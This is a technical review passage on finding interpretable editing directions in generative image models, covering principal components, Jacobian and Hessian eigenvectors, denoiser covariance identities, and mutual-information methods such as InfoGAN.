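| Eyeglasses | 0.24 | 0.37 (gender) | 0.09 | 0.55 (gender) |
| Smile | 0.60 | −0.07 (gender) | 0.42 | −0.16 (eyeglasses) |

For pose, SeFa nearly matches a method that needed a trained classifier and hundreds of thousands of scored images. Its gender direction changes gender about as much as that method's does, but changes age more than twice as much. SeFa has no separate eyeglasses direction. The results listed for eyeglasses are identical to those for gender in every column, so both come from the gender direction. SeFa's age direction adds glasses slightly more than the gender direction does, with a score of 0.10. Even the classifier-based method's eyeglasses direction changes gender more than eyeglasses, so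 eyeglasses are hard to isolate in PGGAN with either method.

Shen and Zhou explain that SeFa missed eyeglasses because their presence isn't a large variation, so it doesn't satisfy SeFa's objective. The failure seems specific to the model, because they show SeFa adding and removing glasses with StyleGAN. SeFa also found controls for brightness and several hairstyles, for which Shen and Zhou had no classifier.

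### Principal components in h-space

The starting noise of a diffusion model has the same drawback as z, since it varies equally in every direction, but the activations in h-space vary more in some directions than in others. Haas and colleagues generated random faces, saved the h-space activations at every denoising step, and computed principal components separately for each step. Their j-th editing direction consists of the j-th component from every step, and each component is applied at the step it came from.

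This assumes that the j-th component has the same meaning at every step. However, the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and two components with similar variances can swap order from one step to the next. Principal component analysis alone does not align components across steps. The assumption is safest for the leading components if their variances are well separated.

On faces, the leading directions controlled pose, gender, age and smile. The random directions that barely altered a face had the same length as these components, so they are a fairer control than the random axes in the cat experiment, which varied less than the principal coordinates. However, almost all the edits affected the whole face. The smile was the only local change Haas and colleagues noticed. No component closed the eyes, an edit they found only with a different method based on the Jacobian. On models of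 churches and bedrooms, the components' effects were harder to interpret. Much of the success may therefore be due to aligned face photographs, in which the same part of the face is always in the same part of the grid.

The choice of what to analyse also affects how local the edits are. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* (2026) applies principal component analysis to identity tokens, a set of vectors that represent one person's face. Components computed from all the tokens together produced coherent changes, such as a gradual change in age, but often altered several parts of the face at once. Components computed from single tokens often had more local effects, and one controlled eye colour. GANSpace similarly makes edits more specific by restricting them to a few layers.

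### Eigenvectors of self-attention weights

A U-Net has no first layer that turns a compact code into an image, so SeFa doesn't transfer directly. *Self-Attention Decomposition for Training Free Diffusion Editing* (Anand, Vali and colleagues, 2025) uses the self-attention layers instead. Self-attention lets each position in the image collect information from the others. Three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, turn each position's activations into a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the second position's value the first receives.

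Anand and colleagues look for the unit vector n that changes the output of this layer most when added to the activations. In SeFa the change was exactly αAn for every image, but here it depends on the image, because attention is not linear. They remove that dependence by considering only small edits and by assuming that the activations are whitened, meaning that all channels vary equally and independently. What remains is a combined matrix,

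C = W_QᵀW_Q + W_KᵀW_K + W_VᵀW_V

and its leading eigenvectors are the editing directions. They apply these during the noisier part of the process, from 80 to 50 percent of the way up the noise scale, where they expect the activations to be closest to whitened.

Some of the approximations in the derivation are rough. One treats SᵀS as the identity matrix, where S holds the attention weights. Those weights are never negative and add up to 1 for each position, so this holds exactly only if each position attends to just one position and no two attend to the same one. Attention normally mixes information from many positions. The derivation also switches between W_VW_Vᵀ and W_VᵀW_V. One order gives the input axes of a matrix and the other its output axes, so the choice matters for reproducing the method. The derivation is best read as a reason to try these eigenvectors, while the evidence that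 they are useful comes from the edits.

On faces, Anand and colleagues' edits did better than those of four other methods in a test of 15 directions on 100 images. They scored 0.75 for agreement with the intended change, compared with 0.58 to 0.65 for the others, and 0.82 for preserving the person's identity, compared with 0.68 to 0.78. The leading eigenvectors controlled broad attributes such as age and gender, and later ones controlled smaller regions of the face. On cats and cars, the edits changed pose and shape. An edit took 3 seconds, compared with 79 for the next fastest method. But the comparison included no random directions, so it doesn't show how much the eigenvectors contribute beyond the choice of layer and denoising steps. The reviewer found the same gap in GANSpace.

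### Does large variance mean a meaningful factor?

All these methods assume that the directions in which activations vary most, or which the weights stretch most, correspond to something a person would name. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), which uses such components on image embeddings, describes them as directions of maximum variance that aren't guaranteed to be meaningful. The assumption often holds for the first few components, but some later components don't match anything a person would name, and some features a person would name don't get a component of their own.

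Some meaningful factors have little variance. In GANSpace's face model, component v₂₀ controlled wrinkles, v₃₇ controlled face roundness and v₅₇ controlled white hair, each in a particular range of layers. Later components also allowed much larger edits, with roundness working up to twenty standard deviations from the average, compared with two for the first ten or so components. A cut-off based on variance would lose such controls. *ELROND* (2026) uses this kind of cut-off when it applies principal component analysis to gradients from a diffusion model, discarding components below a variance threshold as noise.

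Ranking directions by variance puts rare attributes at a particular disadvantage. If an attribute shifts the activations by a distance d when it is present, and a share p of the images have it, it adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance along that direction. This is 0.25d² for an attribute that half of all faces have, but 0.0475d², about a fifth as much, for one that a twentieth have, although each individual edit is just as large.

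The ranking also depends on the scale of the activations, which can be arbitrary. In the example matrix, we can multiply the layer's second output by ten and divide the weights that receive it in the next layer by ten. If the next operation is linear, or only sets negative values to zero, the network still makes exactly the same images. But A is now [[2, 1], [10, 20]], and its first singular vector has turned by about 18 degrees, from (0.71, 0.71) to roughly (0.45, 0.89). Large variance in an internal layer can therefore reflect the scale of the activations as well as differences between the images.

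Diffusion transformers are an extreme case, because a few of their channels have far larger values than the rest. Researchers disagree about whether these "massive activations" are just outliers. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) argue that they carry meaning. In five models, setting the largest channels to zero ruined the images, while zeroing the same number of the smallest had little effect. This is weak evidence on its own, since zeroing a very large value disturbs a network far more than zeroing a small one, whatever the value represents. Their other experiments are more convincing. In FLUX.2-klein, 12 of these channels were enough to separate the main subject from the background. At the best layer, the result had an overlap of about 0.5 with a reference outline, compared with about 0.2 for the 12 smallest channels. Copying such channels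 from one generation into another moved the second image toward the first prompt while preserving much of its original content.

In principal component analysis, axes dominated by the largest channels may still contain information about the subject. The analysis subtracts the average first, so only a channel's fluctuations affect the result, even if its average is large. Dominant channels are a bigger problem for self-attention decomposition. Anand and colleagues suggest extending their method to diffusion transformers, but activations with a few dominant channels are far from whitened. Their experiments used U-Nets, so the two results don't conflict directly.

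### The limits of perpendicular directions

Perpendicular directions make it easier to change one property of an image without changing others. Gaussian codes lie close to a sphere, so a long straight walk leaves the sphere and distorts the image. Spingarn Eliezer and colleagues first tried following the sphere along a great circle toward the chosen direction. This kept the images natural but also changed the code's coordinates along the other directions, so zooming in on a dog also moved it to the centre. They then followed a smaller circle, on which only the zoom coordinate and the coordinate with the weakest effect change. The average sideways shift fell to 0.01, compared with 0.06 to 0.10 for three other kinds of walk, though the zoom was slightly weaker. Holding the other coordinates fixed is simple only because the directions are perpendicular.

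The directions of the attributes need not be at right angles to each other. Suppose two attributes vary independently and by equal amounts, but their directions e₁ and e₂ are 60 degrees apart. The first principal component is then parallel to e₁ + e₂, with three times the variance of the second, which is parallel to e₁ − e₂. Moving along the first component raises both attributes together, and moving along the second raises one while lowering the other. More samples don't help, because these are the true principal components of the distribution. SeFa has the same problem when the two largest effects in A are not at right angles. This may be one reason why SeFa's gender direction also ages the face, though correlations in the training photographs are another.

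Zhang and Schomaker argue that directions should be statistically independent, while principal components are only uncorrelated. Independence in the latent codes can't single out any directions, because Gaussian codes have independent coordinates along any set of perpendicular axes. Zhang and Schomaker therefore apply independent component analysis to the weights of the first layer, treating them as data. On 100 generated faces, two judges found the method's smile and hair edits more accurate than SeFa's. The method chooses axes by a different criterion than SeFa but still requires them to be perpendicular, and it gave the same head pose direction.

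If A stretches two directions equally, it also stretches every combination of them by the same amount, so the calculation identifies only the plane they span. When the values are nearly equal, a small change in the sample or the weights can rotate the axes substantially. *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery* (2023) changes the generator instead of the search, fine-tuning StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 with a low-rank orthogonal projection matrix for about one percent of their original training steps. The low rank leaves fewer directions, each meant to have a visible effect, and the edits became more precise without a loss of image quality. However, if the matrix stretches all the remaining directions equally, ‖An‖² no longer ranks them, so the axes have to come from how the matrix is built and trained.

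Finally, a space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so W has at most 512, no matter how many attributes the generator can vary.

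## Directions that change the image most

SeFa ranks directions by how much a generator's first layer stretches them. That layer is linear, so the ranking is the same for every image. If the whole generator is used instead, each image has its own ranking, because the later layers respond differently to different latent codes.

A small step v from the latent code z changes the image by approximately Jv, where J is the generator's Jacobian at z. The squared size of the change is

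‖Jv‖² = vᵀJᵀJv

This is SeFa's objective with J in place of A, so it has the same kind of solution. The unit vector with the largest effect, v₁, is the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ, which is also the first input singular vector of J. The next one, v₂, has the largest effect among the vectors perpendicular to v₁, and so on. The singular value σᵢ is the rate at which the image changes along vᵢ. The changes in the image are also perpendicular to each other, since for two different singular vectors

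(Jvᵢ)ᵀ(Jvⱼ) = vᵢᵀJᵀJvⱼ = σⱼ² · vᵢᵀvⱼ = 0

However, two perpendicular changes can be part of the same attribute. Changes to separate parts of an image are always perpendicular, so one singular vector could move the mouth and another the eyes, even though a smile involves both.

### Following the strongest direction

Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, tried these vectors on a GAN that generates small images of faces. In one face, the first two vectors changed hair length and head angle, the third shortened the fringe, the fourth and fifth changed the background colour, and the sixth and seventh changed hair colour.

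Because the Jacobian changes from code to code, a larger edit has to follow a curve. To trace the curve for the k-th singular vector, Ramesh and colleagues

1. compute the k-th eigenvector of JᵀJ at the current code;
2. reverse it if it points back toward the previous code, since the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary;
3. in some experiments, average it with the previous direction to smooth the curve;
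4. take a small step and start again.

In a GAN trained on bedrooms, the curve for the first vector smoothly changed the camera angle and preserved the contents of the room. Attributes were separated less cleanly in a GAN trained on white squares, ellipses and hearts. Along the first curve, a square shrank, turned into a heart, grew again and began to rotate. Each short stretch changed only one or two attributes, but the whole curve changed several. Some mixing was unavoidable in this test, because the GAN had only three latent numbers and the shapes varied in more than three ways.

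The face GAN had a similar problem across images. The curve for the first vector changed head angle from one starting face, gender from another, hair length from a third and hair colour from a fourth. This is probably because the method identifies a direction by its rank. If the effect of hair colour grows along the curve until it exceeds that of head angle, the two directions swap ranks, and the curve for the first vector starts to change hair colour instead of head angle.

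### A distance closer to human perception

Pixel differences are a poor measure of how much an image has changed to a human eye. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (Wang and Ponce, 2021) replaces them with LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations of an image recognition network and approximates human judgements of similarity. The squared distance between the images from z and z + v has its minimum, zero, at v = 0, so for small v it grows in proportion to vᵀHv, where H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. H defines a length for small steps from each point in latent space, which makes it a Riemannian metric. Up to a constant factor, H is again JᵀJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the generator followed by the recognition network.

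In the GANs that Wang and Ponce tested, from early models to StyleGAN2, the eigenvalues of H spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. A few directions therefore account for most of the possible change. In BigGAN, the top eigenvectors changed head direction, size and distance from the camera, while lower-ranked ones changed the background, the shading or barely visible details.

This structure is hard to see from random directions, which all seem about equally strong. The effect of a random direction is a weighted average of all the eigenvalues, and Wang and Ponce show that its variance is only 2/(n + 2) of the variance among the eigenvalues, where n is the dimension of the latent space. For BigGAN, which has 256 latent dimensions, the standard deviation of the effect is about 9 percent of the standard deviation among the eigenvalues.

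The weakest directions span a subspace in which movement barely changes the image, so adding one of them to a useful direction hardly affects the edit. Two directions can therefore be far apart in angle and still produce nearly the same edit. Wang and Ponce removed large parts of directions found by other methods without changing the meaning of the edits, and they suggest that the purest version of a direction is the one that makes the change with the smallest step.

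Their analysis also helps explain why SeFa works even though it ignores most of the network. In BigGAN, the later layers also strongly amplify the directions that the first layers amplify most. When Wang and Ponce shuffled the weights, this pattern disappeared and the eigenvalues became more equal. Training therefore aligns the layers, so the first layer's strongest directions are a good approximation of the whole generator's.

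### Local directions in W

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, compute the Jacobian of StyleGAN's mapping network alone and use its output singular vectors as directions in W. These are the directions in which w varies most when z varies slightly around one point. Choi and colleagues prove that, under a linear approximation of the network, they equal the principal components of such a local sample of w. The method is therefore a local version of GANSpace, and it does not account for how strongly w affects the image. It takes about 0.05 seconds per image on an ordinary graphics card, whereas Ramesh and colleagues' method took hours per image on the same kind of model.

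Large edits along these local directions damaged faces less than large edits along GANSpace's or SeFa's directions. Choi and colleagues measured this with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real photographs and is lower for better images. GANSpace and SeFa also had low FID for small edits, but their FID rose sharply for large ones. A curved version of the local method did even better. It recomputes the directions after each step and follows the one most similar to the previous direction, even if its rank has changed.

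Choi and colleagues tested whether the local directions agree across W by comparing the subspaces spanned by the leading directions at pairs of points. Subspaces at two random points differed much more than those at two neighbouring points, but less than two random subspaces would. They conclude that W is warped, which limits what any single set of directions can do.

Wang and Ponce's results seem more favourable to global directions than Choi and colleagues' results, but the two findings are compatible. Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors of H at one point, measured their effects at another, and compared those effects with the eigenvalues at the second point. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation averaged 0.93 in BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.89 in StyleGAN's W and 0.64 to 0.73 in its Z. Because the eigenvalues span so many orders of magnitude, a high correlation mainly means that strong and weak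 directions remain so. The strongest direction can still turn considerably within the strong subspace, and Choi and colleagues' comparison can detect such turns. Choi and colleagues also measured the mapping network, while Wang and Ponce measured the path to the image.

### Training penalties that separate the coordinates

A generator can also be trained so that its coordinate axes are already useful directions. Ramesh and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the first k singular vectors toward the first k axes. On the dataset of simple shapes, their GAN scored 92 out of 100 on a standard test of disentanglement. An earlier GAN method scored 73.5, and the β-VAE, a different kind of generator that makes blurrier images, scored 99. On faces, neighbouring coordinates still shared attributes. In one model, coordinates 1 to 3 all changed hair darkness, and coordinates 4 to 6 all changed the smile.

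*The Hessian Penalty* (2020) uses the second derivatives of the generator's output. Let H now be the matrix of second derivatives of one output value with respect to the latent code. If the entry Hᵢⱼ is zero, the effect of changing zᵢ does not depend on zⱼ. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all such entries off the diagonal. Computing H in full is slow, but there is a shortcut. Take a random vector v whose entries are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Then

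vᵀHv = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Hᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ

The first sum is the same for every v, because vᵢ² = 1. All the variation comes from the second sum, and its variance is 4 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Hᵢⱼ², which is proportional to the penalty. The quantity vᵀHv is a second derivative along v, so three nearby images are enough to estimate it:

vᵀHv ≈ [G(z + εv) − 2G(z) + G(z − εv)] / ε²

In practice, two random vectors per training step are typically enough.

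*Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation* (2021) penalises overlap between the changes themselves:

Σᵢ≠ⱼ [(∂G/∂zᵢ)ᵀ(∂G/∂zⱼ)]²

These products are the off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ. If they are all zero, the coordinate axes are singular vectors of J. Ramesh and colleagues wanted the leading singular vectors to align with the coordinate axes.

Two small examples show how the penalties differ. If the output is z₁ + z₂, both coordinates have the same effect. The Hessian Penalty is zero because the function is linear, but the Jacobian penalty is not zero. Suppose instead that the coordinates are an object's distance r from the centre and its angle θ, and the output is its position, (r cos θ, r sin θ). Most people would call these separate controls. The Jacobian penalty is zero because the movements are perpendicular, but the Hessian Penalty is positive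 because the same change in angle moves the object further when r is larger.

Some theory supports aligning the axes with the singular vectors. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) defines disentanglement as a split of the distribution of generated data into independent factors, each controlled by one latent coordinate. It proves that such a split exists if and only if the singular vectors lie along the latent axes and a second condition holds. But a statistically independent factor may not be easy to name.

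### Three Jacobians in a diffusion model

In a diffusion model, the directions depend on the choice of input and output for the Jacobian. Haas and colleagues measure how the h-space activations affect the predicted noise at one denoising step, with the noisy image held fixed. The Jacobian of the predicted clean image differs only by a constant factor, −√(1 − aₜ)/√aₜ, so it has the same singular vectors in the same order. The directions that change the predicted noise most therefore also change the predicted clean image most.

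On faces, the method produced local edits that principal components had not, such as opening and closing the eyes or mouth and raising the eyebrows. Each denoising step has its own singular vectors, and Haas and colleagues got the best edits by applying one step's vectors at every step. With k vectors from each of T steps, there are kT candidates, so a person still has to search through many edits to find the good ones.

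They can also restrict the search to a region, such as the mouth, by setting the predicted noise outside it to zero before computing the Jacobian. This finds the directions that change the region most, but those directions can also change the rest of the image. Choi and colleagues describe a GAN method by Zhu and colleagues that addresses this by taking the strongest direction for the region and removing the part that would change anything outside it.

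In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) measure how the noisy image affects h-space. They define the size of a step in the noisy image by the distance it produces in h-space, because distances between noisy images have little meaning, while equal steps in h-space have roughly equal effects. To keep the calculation manageable, they sum each h-space channel over its positions. They apply the edit as a step in the noisy image. After the edit, they rescale the contrast of the predicted clean image, because later denoising steps can amplify the edit and distort the final picture.

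LOCO Edit, the method of *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024), uses the Jacobian that maps changes in the noisy image directly to changes in the predicted clean image. The rank of this Jacobian was less than a tenth of the maximum at noise levels between 0.2 and 0.7, where 0 is a clean image and 1 is pure noise. It was nearly full at both ends of the scale. Over part of the low-rank range, the prediction also changed almost linearly with small steps, so a direction keeps its effect over a useful distance. The rank is low only relative to the maximum, since a tenth of the dimensions of a 256 by 256 pixel image is almost 20,000 directions.

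| Method | Small change in | Measured effect on | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | h-space | Predicted noise, or equivalently the predicted clean image | Finds local edits that transfer between faces | Leaves out what the skip connections carry |
| Park and colleagues | Noisy image | h-space, summed over positions | Uses a space where distances are meaningful | A large change in h-space is only indirectly a change in the image |
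| LOCO Edit | Noisy image | Predicted clean image | Low rank and nearly linear at middle noise levels | Many directions remain |

### Finding the vectors without storing the matrix

For the face model that Haas and colleagues used, the Jacobian from h-space to the predicted noise has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or about 6.4 billion entries at every denoising step. Power iteration finds its leading singular vectors without computing these entries. For a function f with input h, the method is:

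1. Start with a random unit vector v.
2. Compute u = Jv, the rate at which f(h + av) changes as a increases from zero.
3. Compute Jᵀu, the gradient of the single number f(h)ᵀu with respect to h, with u held fixed.
4. Scale the result to length 1, use it as the new v, and repeat from step 2.

Software for training neural networks can already do steps 2 and 3. To see why the method works, write the starting vector as a sum of singular vectors, Σ cᵢvᵢ. Each round multiplies it by JᵀJ, so after m rounds, before scaling, it is

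Σ σᵢ²ᵐcᵢvᵢ

The component with the largest σ grows fastest and eventually dominates. The example matrix from SeFa, [[2, 1], [1, 2]], has singular values 3 and 1. With this matrix, the starting vector (1, 0) becomes (0.78, 0.62) after one round and (0.72, 0.70) after two, close to the exact answer of (0.71, 0.71). Convergence is much slower if the leading singular values are close together. To find several vectors, Haas and colleagues run the method on all of them at once and make them perpendicular in every round, since otherwise they would all converge to v₁.

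In *JIVE*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured the time and memory needed on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1. One pass through the network took 0.31 seconds, and one round of power iteration took 1.30 seconds. Memory use rose from 22 to 35 gigabytes because step 3 has to keep the network's intermediate results. They estimated the result of step 2 by running the network on two nearby inputs and dividing the difference in output by the distance between the inputs.

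### From one image to others

A singular vector is computed for one image, and the simplest way to edit other images is to reuse it. Haas and colleagues added directions from one face to other faces at the same strength, and eyes and mouths changed in similar ways. This fits the earlier finding that a shift in h-space has much the same effect on different images. As with principal components, though, directions from models of churches and bedrooms were harder to interpret.

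Park and colleagues average directions over many images. They convert each singular vector of the noisy image into its effect on h-space, match the most similar directions from different images, and take the mean. To edit a new image, they convert the mean back into a step in that image's noise. At the start of generation, the leading directions from different images matched much better than random ones. Closer to the clean image, many directions have similar singular values, which makes averaging unreliable. The directions change coarse attributes early in generation and fine detail later.

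Wang and Ponce instead average the matrices H across images, then compute the eigenvectors of the average. This avoids having to match directions between images, because H doesn't depend on the signs of its eigenvectors or the order in which they are listed. However, averaging can mix together directions that differ between images.

Even within one image, a direction may not remain valid for a long edit, so Park and colleagues recompute it after each step. They project the old direction, in h-space, onto the leading directions at the new point and restore its length, which approximates parallel transport.

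How necessary this is depends on how curved the space is. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found surprisingly little curvature in variational autoencoders, which are generators trained together with a network that encodes images, so straight lines were close to the shortest paths. It covered only one type of network and two datasets of real images. *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models* (2025) notes that the output of leading image generators often changes abruptly during a gradual move between two images. A Jacobian computed on one side of such a jump is of little use on the other.

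### Why this should work for an ideal denoiser

In a GAN, nothing guarantees that the strongest directions lead to realistic images. For a perfect denoiser there is such a reason, because its Jacobian is proportional to a covariance matrix of clean images. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026), in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, derive this for the mixing formula common in flow matching,

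xₜ = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·ε

where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image. Many clean images x₀ could have led to the same noisy image xₜ. The denoiser with the smallest average squared error predicts their mean, x̂₀ = E[x₀ | xₜ]. The question is how this mean moves when xₜ changes.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a clean image given the noisy one is

p(x₀ | xₜ) = p(xₜ | x₀) · p(x₀) / p(xₜ)

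The noise is Gaussian, so log p(xₜ | x₀) equals −‖xₜ − t·x₀‖² / 2(1 − t)² plus a constant. Taking the gradient of the logarithm with respect to xₜ gives

∇ log p(x₀ | xₜ) = (t·x₀ − xₜ)/(1 − t)² − ∇ log p(xₜ)

Probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of the left side over all x₀, weighted by p(x₀ | xₜ), is zero. The last term must therefore equal the average of the term before it, (t·x̂₀ − xₜ)/(1 − t)². Substituting this gives

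∇ log p(x₀ | xₜ) = t·(x₀ − x̂₀)/(1 − t)²

A clean image thus becomes more probable if xₜ moves toward it from the current mean. The Jacobian of the mean follows by differentiating x̂₀ = ∫ x₀ · p(x₀ | xₜ) dx₀:

J = t/(1 − t)² · E[x₀(x₀ − x̂₀)ᵀ | xₜ] = t/(1 − t)² · Cov(x₀ | xₜ)

The last step holds because x₀ − x̂₀ averages to zero, so replacing the first x₀ with x₀ − x̂₀ doesn't change the result. With Ho and colleagues' mixing formula, the factor is √aₜ/(1 − aₜ).

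A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so its eigenvectors are also its singular vectors. The directions that most affect the prediction are therefore the principal components of the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Choosing directions by effect or by variance gives the same result here, whereas it gave different directions in StyleGAN's W.

For example, suppose a pixel is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, and t = 0.5. The ideal prediction is tanh(2xₜ). At xₜ = 0 the two values are equally likely, so the variance is 1 and the Jacobian is 0.5/0.25 = 2. Increasing xₜ to 0.1 moves the prediction from 0 to about 0.2. At xₜ = 0.5 the prediction is 0.76 and the variance is 0.42, so the Jacobian falls to 0.84. Similarly, if a noisy face could have open or closed eyes, a small step can shift the prediction toward one or the other, but it has less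 effect once one is much more likely.

The identity applies to the Jacobian that LOCO Edit uses. It doesn't directly cover Haas and colleagues' Jacobian, whose input is h-space, or Park and colleagues', whose output is h-space. The identity is exact only for the ideal denoiser. A trained network's Jacobian is not perfectly symmetric and can have negative eigenvalues.

### Larger eigenvalues in better generators

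Graikos and colleagues used the Jacobian to compare three diffusion transformers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The models were the small SiT-S, the large SiT-XL, and an SiT-XL trained with an additional method called REPA. Because the ideal Jacobian is symmetric, they multiplied only by J in their power iteration and skipped the compute-intensive multiplication by Jᵀ. They computed the ten leading eigenvalues for 100 images at each of 19 noise levels.

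The eigenvalues were smallest for SiT-S and largest for SiT-XL with REPA, the same order as the quality of the generated images. The eigenvalues differed most clearly at the early and middle denoising steps, although the models' denoising errors were almost the same. Graikos and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the small model gives similar predictions for all noisy images near a given one, while better models respond to small differences.

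Three models are a small sample, and they differ in more than their eigenvalues, so Graikos and colleagues also changed the eigenvalues during training. Let r = x̂₀ − x₀ be the prediction error. They added a second denoising task in which the noisy input is shifted by −δr, toward the correct answer, while the target remains x₀. The easiest way for the model to reduce its error on this task is to respond more strongly to the shift. By the covariance identity, prediction errors lie mostly along the leading eigenvectors, so the stronger response mainly increases the largest eigenvalues. Another version shifts the input by random noise, which penalises responses in all directions.

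In SiT-S, the first penalty raised the leading eigenvalues and improved FID from 59.8 to 54.4. The random version improved it to 56.1, and both together to 52.4. These results are without guidance, a common technique that strengthens the effect of the label or prompt. With mild guidance, the random version did better than the first penalty, improving FID from 30.6 to 27.7, compared with 29.2. Demanding an even stronger response made the results worse. This fits the identity, in which the right eigenvalues depend on the images and larger ones are not always better. The experiment supports a causal link between the Jacobian and image quality, but it did not test whether the eigenvectors of better models are easier to interpret.

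### Does a strong effect mean a single attribute?

Wang and Ponce studied this question with 185 people and four GANs. In each trial, participants saw five images changed along the same direction and described what the changes had in common. Each direction was one of the top ten eigenvectors, one of the bottom ten, or a random vector perpendicular to the top fifteen.

| | Top eigenvectors | Random, perpendicular to the top | Bottom eigenvectors |
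|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw a change | 93.5% | 89.8% | 48.5% |
| Similarity of the five changes (1 to 9) | 6.72 | 6.42 | 6.12 |
| Difficulty of describing the change (1 to 9) | 4.91 | 4.82 | 5.69 |

The top eigenvectors needed steps 5 to 10 times shorter than the other directions to change the image, and their effects were slightly more consistent across images. But participants found them no easier to describe than random directions, and the small difference was well within chance. The ranking therefore separates visible changes from invisible ones but does little to identify which visible changes people can name. Participants' descriptions test interpretability more directly than selected example images do, although a change that is easy to describe can still combine several attributes.

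JIVE uses strong directions to make the images for one prompt more varied, which doesn't require each direction to change only one feature. It shifts the starting noise along a random combination of the four leading singular vectors. For the prompt "A scientist", FLUX.1-schnell normally produced similar compositions, but with the shift it produced different people against different backgrounds. On a set of 504 prompts, the average pixel distance between images for the same prompt rose from 324 to 458. An automatic score for image quality fell from 0.67 to 0.60, and a score for human preference fell from 28.7 to 25.6. These results show that large steps along the strongest directions can lower image quality, even though an ideal denoiser's directions come from realistic images. They don't show that each vector is entangled, because Zhang and colleagues combined several vectors and used large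 steps.

The covariance identity does not guarantee nameable attributes either, because principal components of the possible clean images can mix attributes, as other principal components do. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (Yun, Belsten and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that found that the leading eigenvectors of denoisers are often wave-like patterns along the outlines of objects. These patterns deform the image realistically, but few people would think of them as separate controls. In Yun and colleagues' own example, a diffusion model received an image of short, separate line segments, and its leading eigenvectors joined some of them into continuous contours. They call this kind of analysis "only local and anecdotal" because it describes how the output responds near one image without identifying the parts of the network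 that cause the response.

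## Directions whose effects can be told apart

Ranking directions by strength scores each one separately. Another approach scores the whole set by how well an observer can tell from the images which direction caused each change. The observer is usually a second neural network trained at the same time as the directions. If two directions both turn the head and lighten the hair, the observer will confuse them, so a search that penalises confusion should push them toward different attributes.

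### InfoGAN

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, built this principle into the training of a GAN. Their generator receives the usual noise z and a short extra vector c, whose entries are either categories or continuous numbers. Each entry of c is meant to control one visible attribute. An ordinary GAN is free to ignore c, so they add a reward for the mutual information between c and the image x = G(z, c):

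I(c; x) = H(c) − H(c | x)

H(c) is the uncertainty about c before seeing the image, and H(c | x) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Calculating H(c | x) requires P(c | x), the true probability of each value of c given the image, which is unknown. A network Q therefore estimates it. For any Q,

I(c; x) = H(c) + E[log Q(c | x)] + E[KL(P(c | x) ‖ Q(c | x))]

The last term measures how far Q's estimate is from the truth. It is never negative, so dropping it from the right side leaves a lower bound on the mutual information. Training adjusts both G and Q to raise this bound, so G learns to make c visible in its output while Q learns to estimate c from that output. Q shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

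On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one category with ten equally likely values. The bound quickly reached the category's entropy, ln 10 or about 2.30, so Q could predict the value from the image almost perfectly. The values mostly corresponded to digits, and matching each value to a digit gave a classifier with a 5 percent error rate. Two continuous entries controlled the digits' slant and width. On photographs of celebrities, other entries controlled head pose, glasses, hairstyle and emotion.

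"Without labels" needs some qualification here. Giving the generator a category with ten values builds in the knowledge that there are ten digits. For each attribute of computer-rendered faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues also trained the model five times and picked the run that most resembled earlier results obtained with labels. They used separate training settings for pose, elevation and lighting.

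### Guessing the direction and its strength

InfoGAN requires training a new generator, and Voynov and Babenko point out that GANs trained for disentanglement often make poorer and less varied images. They instead search a finished generator, which stays unchanged. The K candidate directions are the columns a₁, …, a_K of a matrix A, and a network R, the reconstructor, is the observer. In each training step, they

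1. draw a latent code z, a direction number k and a strength ε between −6 and 6;
2. generate the images G(z) and G(z + εaₖ);
3. give both images to R, which outputs a guess k̂ for the direction and ε̂ for the strength;
4. adjust A and R together to reduce the loss

L = cross-entropy(k, k̂) + λ · |ε − ε̂|

with λ = 0.25. The cross-entropy is low when R gives a high probability to the correct direction. It is closely related to InfoGAN's bound. The K directions are equally likely, so the mutual information between k and the pair of images is at least ln K minus the average cross-entropy. InfoGAN raises its bound by changing the generator, while this method changes only A.

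The matrix starts as the identity, so each direction is initially a coordinate axis. On MNIST, one direction at first changed both the digit and its stroke thickness, but by the end of training changed only the thickness.

Without a limit on column length, the search can make directions easy to identify just by lengthening their columns. A typical latent code of 128 numbers has a length of about 11. If a column grows much longer than that, z hardly affects the sum z + εaₖ, and the generator makes nearly the same image from every code. R can then identify the direction from that one image. Voynov and Babenko often saw columns grow this way, so they fix every column's length at 1, which limits the shift to 6.

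Even then, a direction can lead all images to the same picture, and the cross-entropy does not prevent this. The strength term keeps the loss high for such a direction, because R cannot estimate ε when shifts of different strengths end in the same picture. Without this term, the search on MNIST found such collapsed directions.

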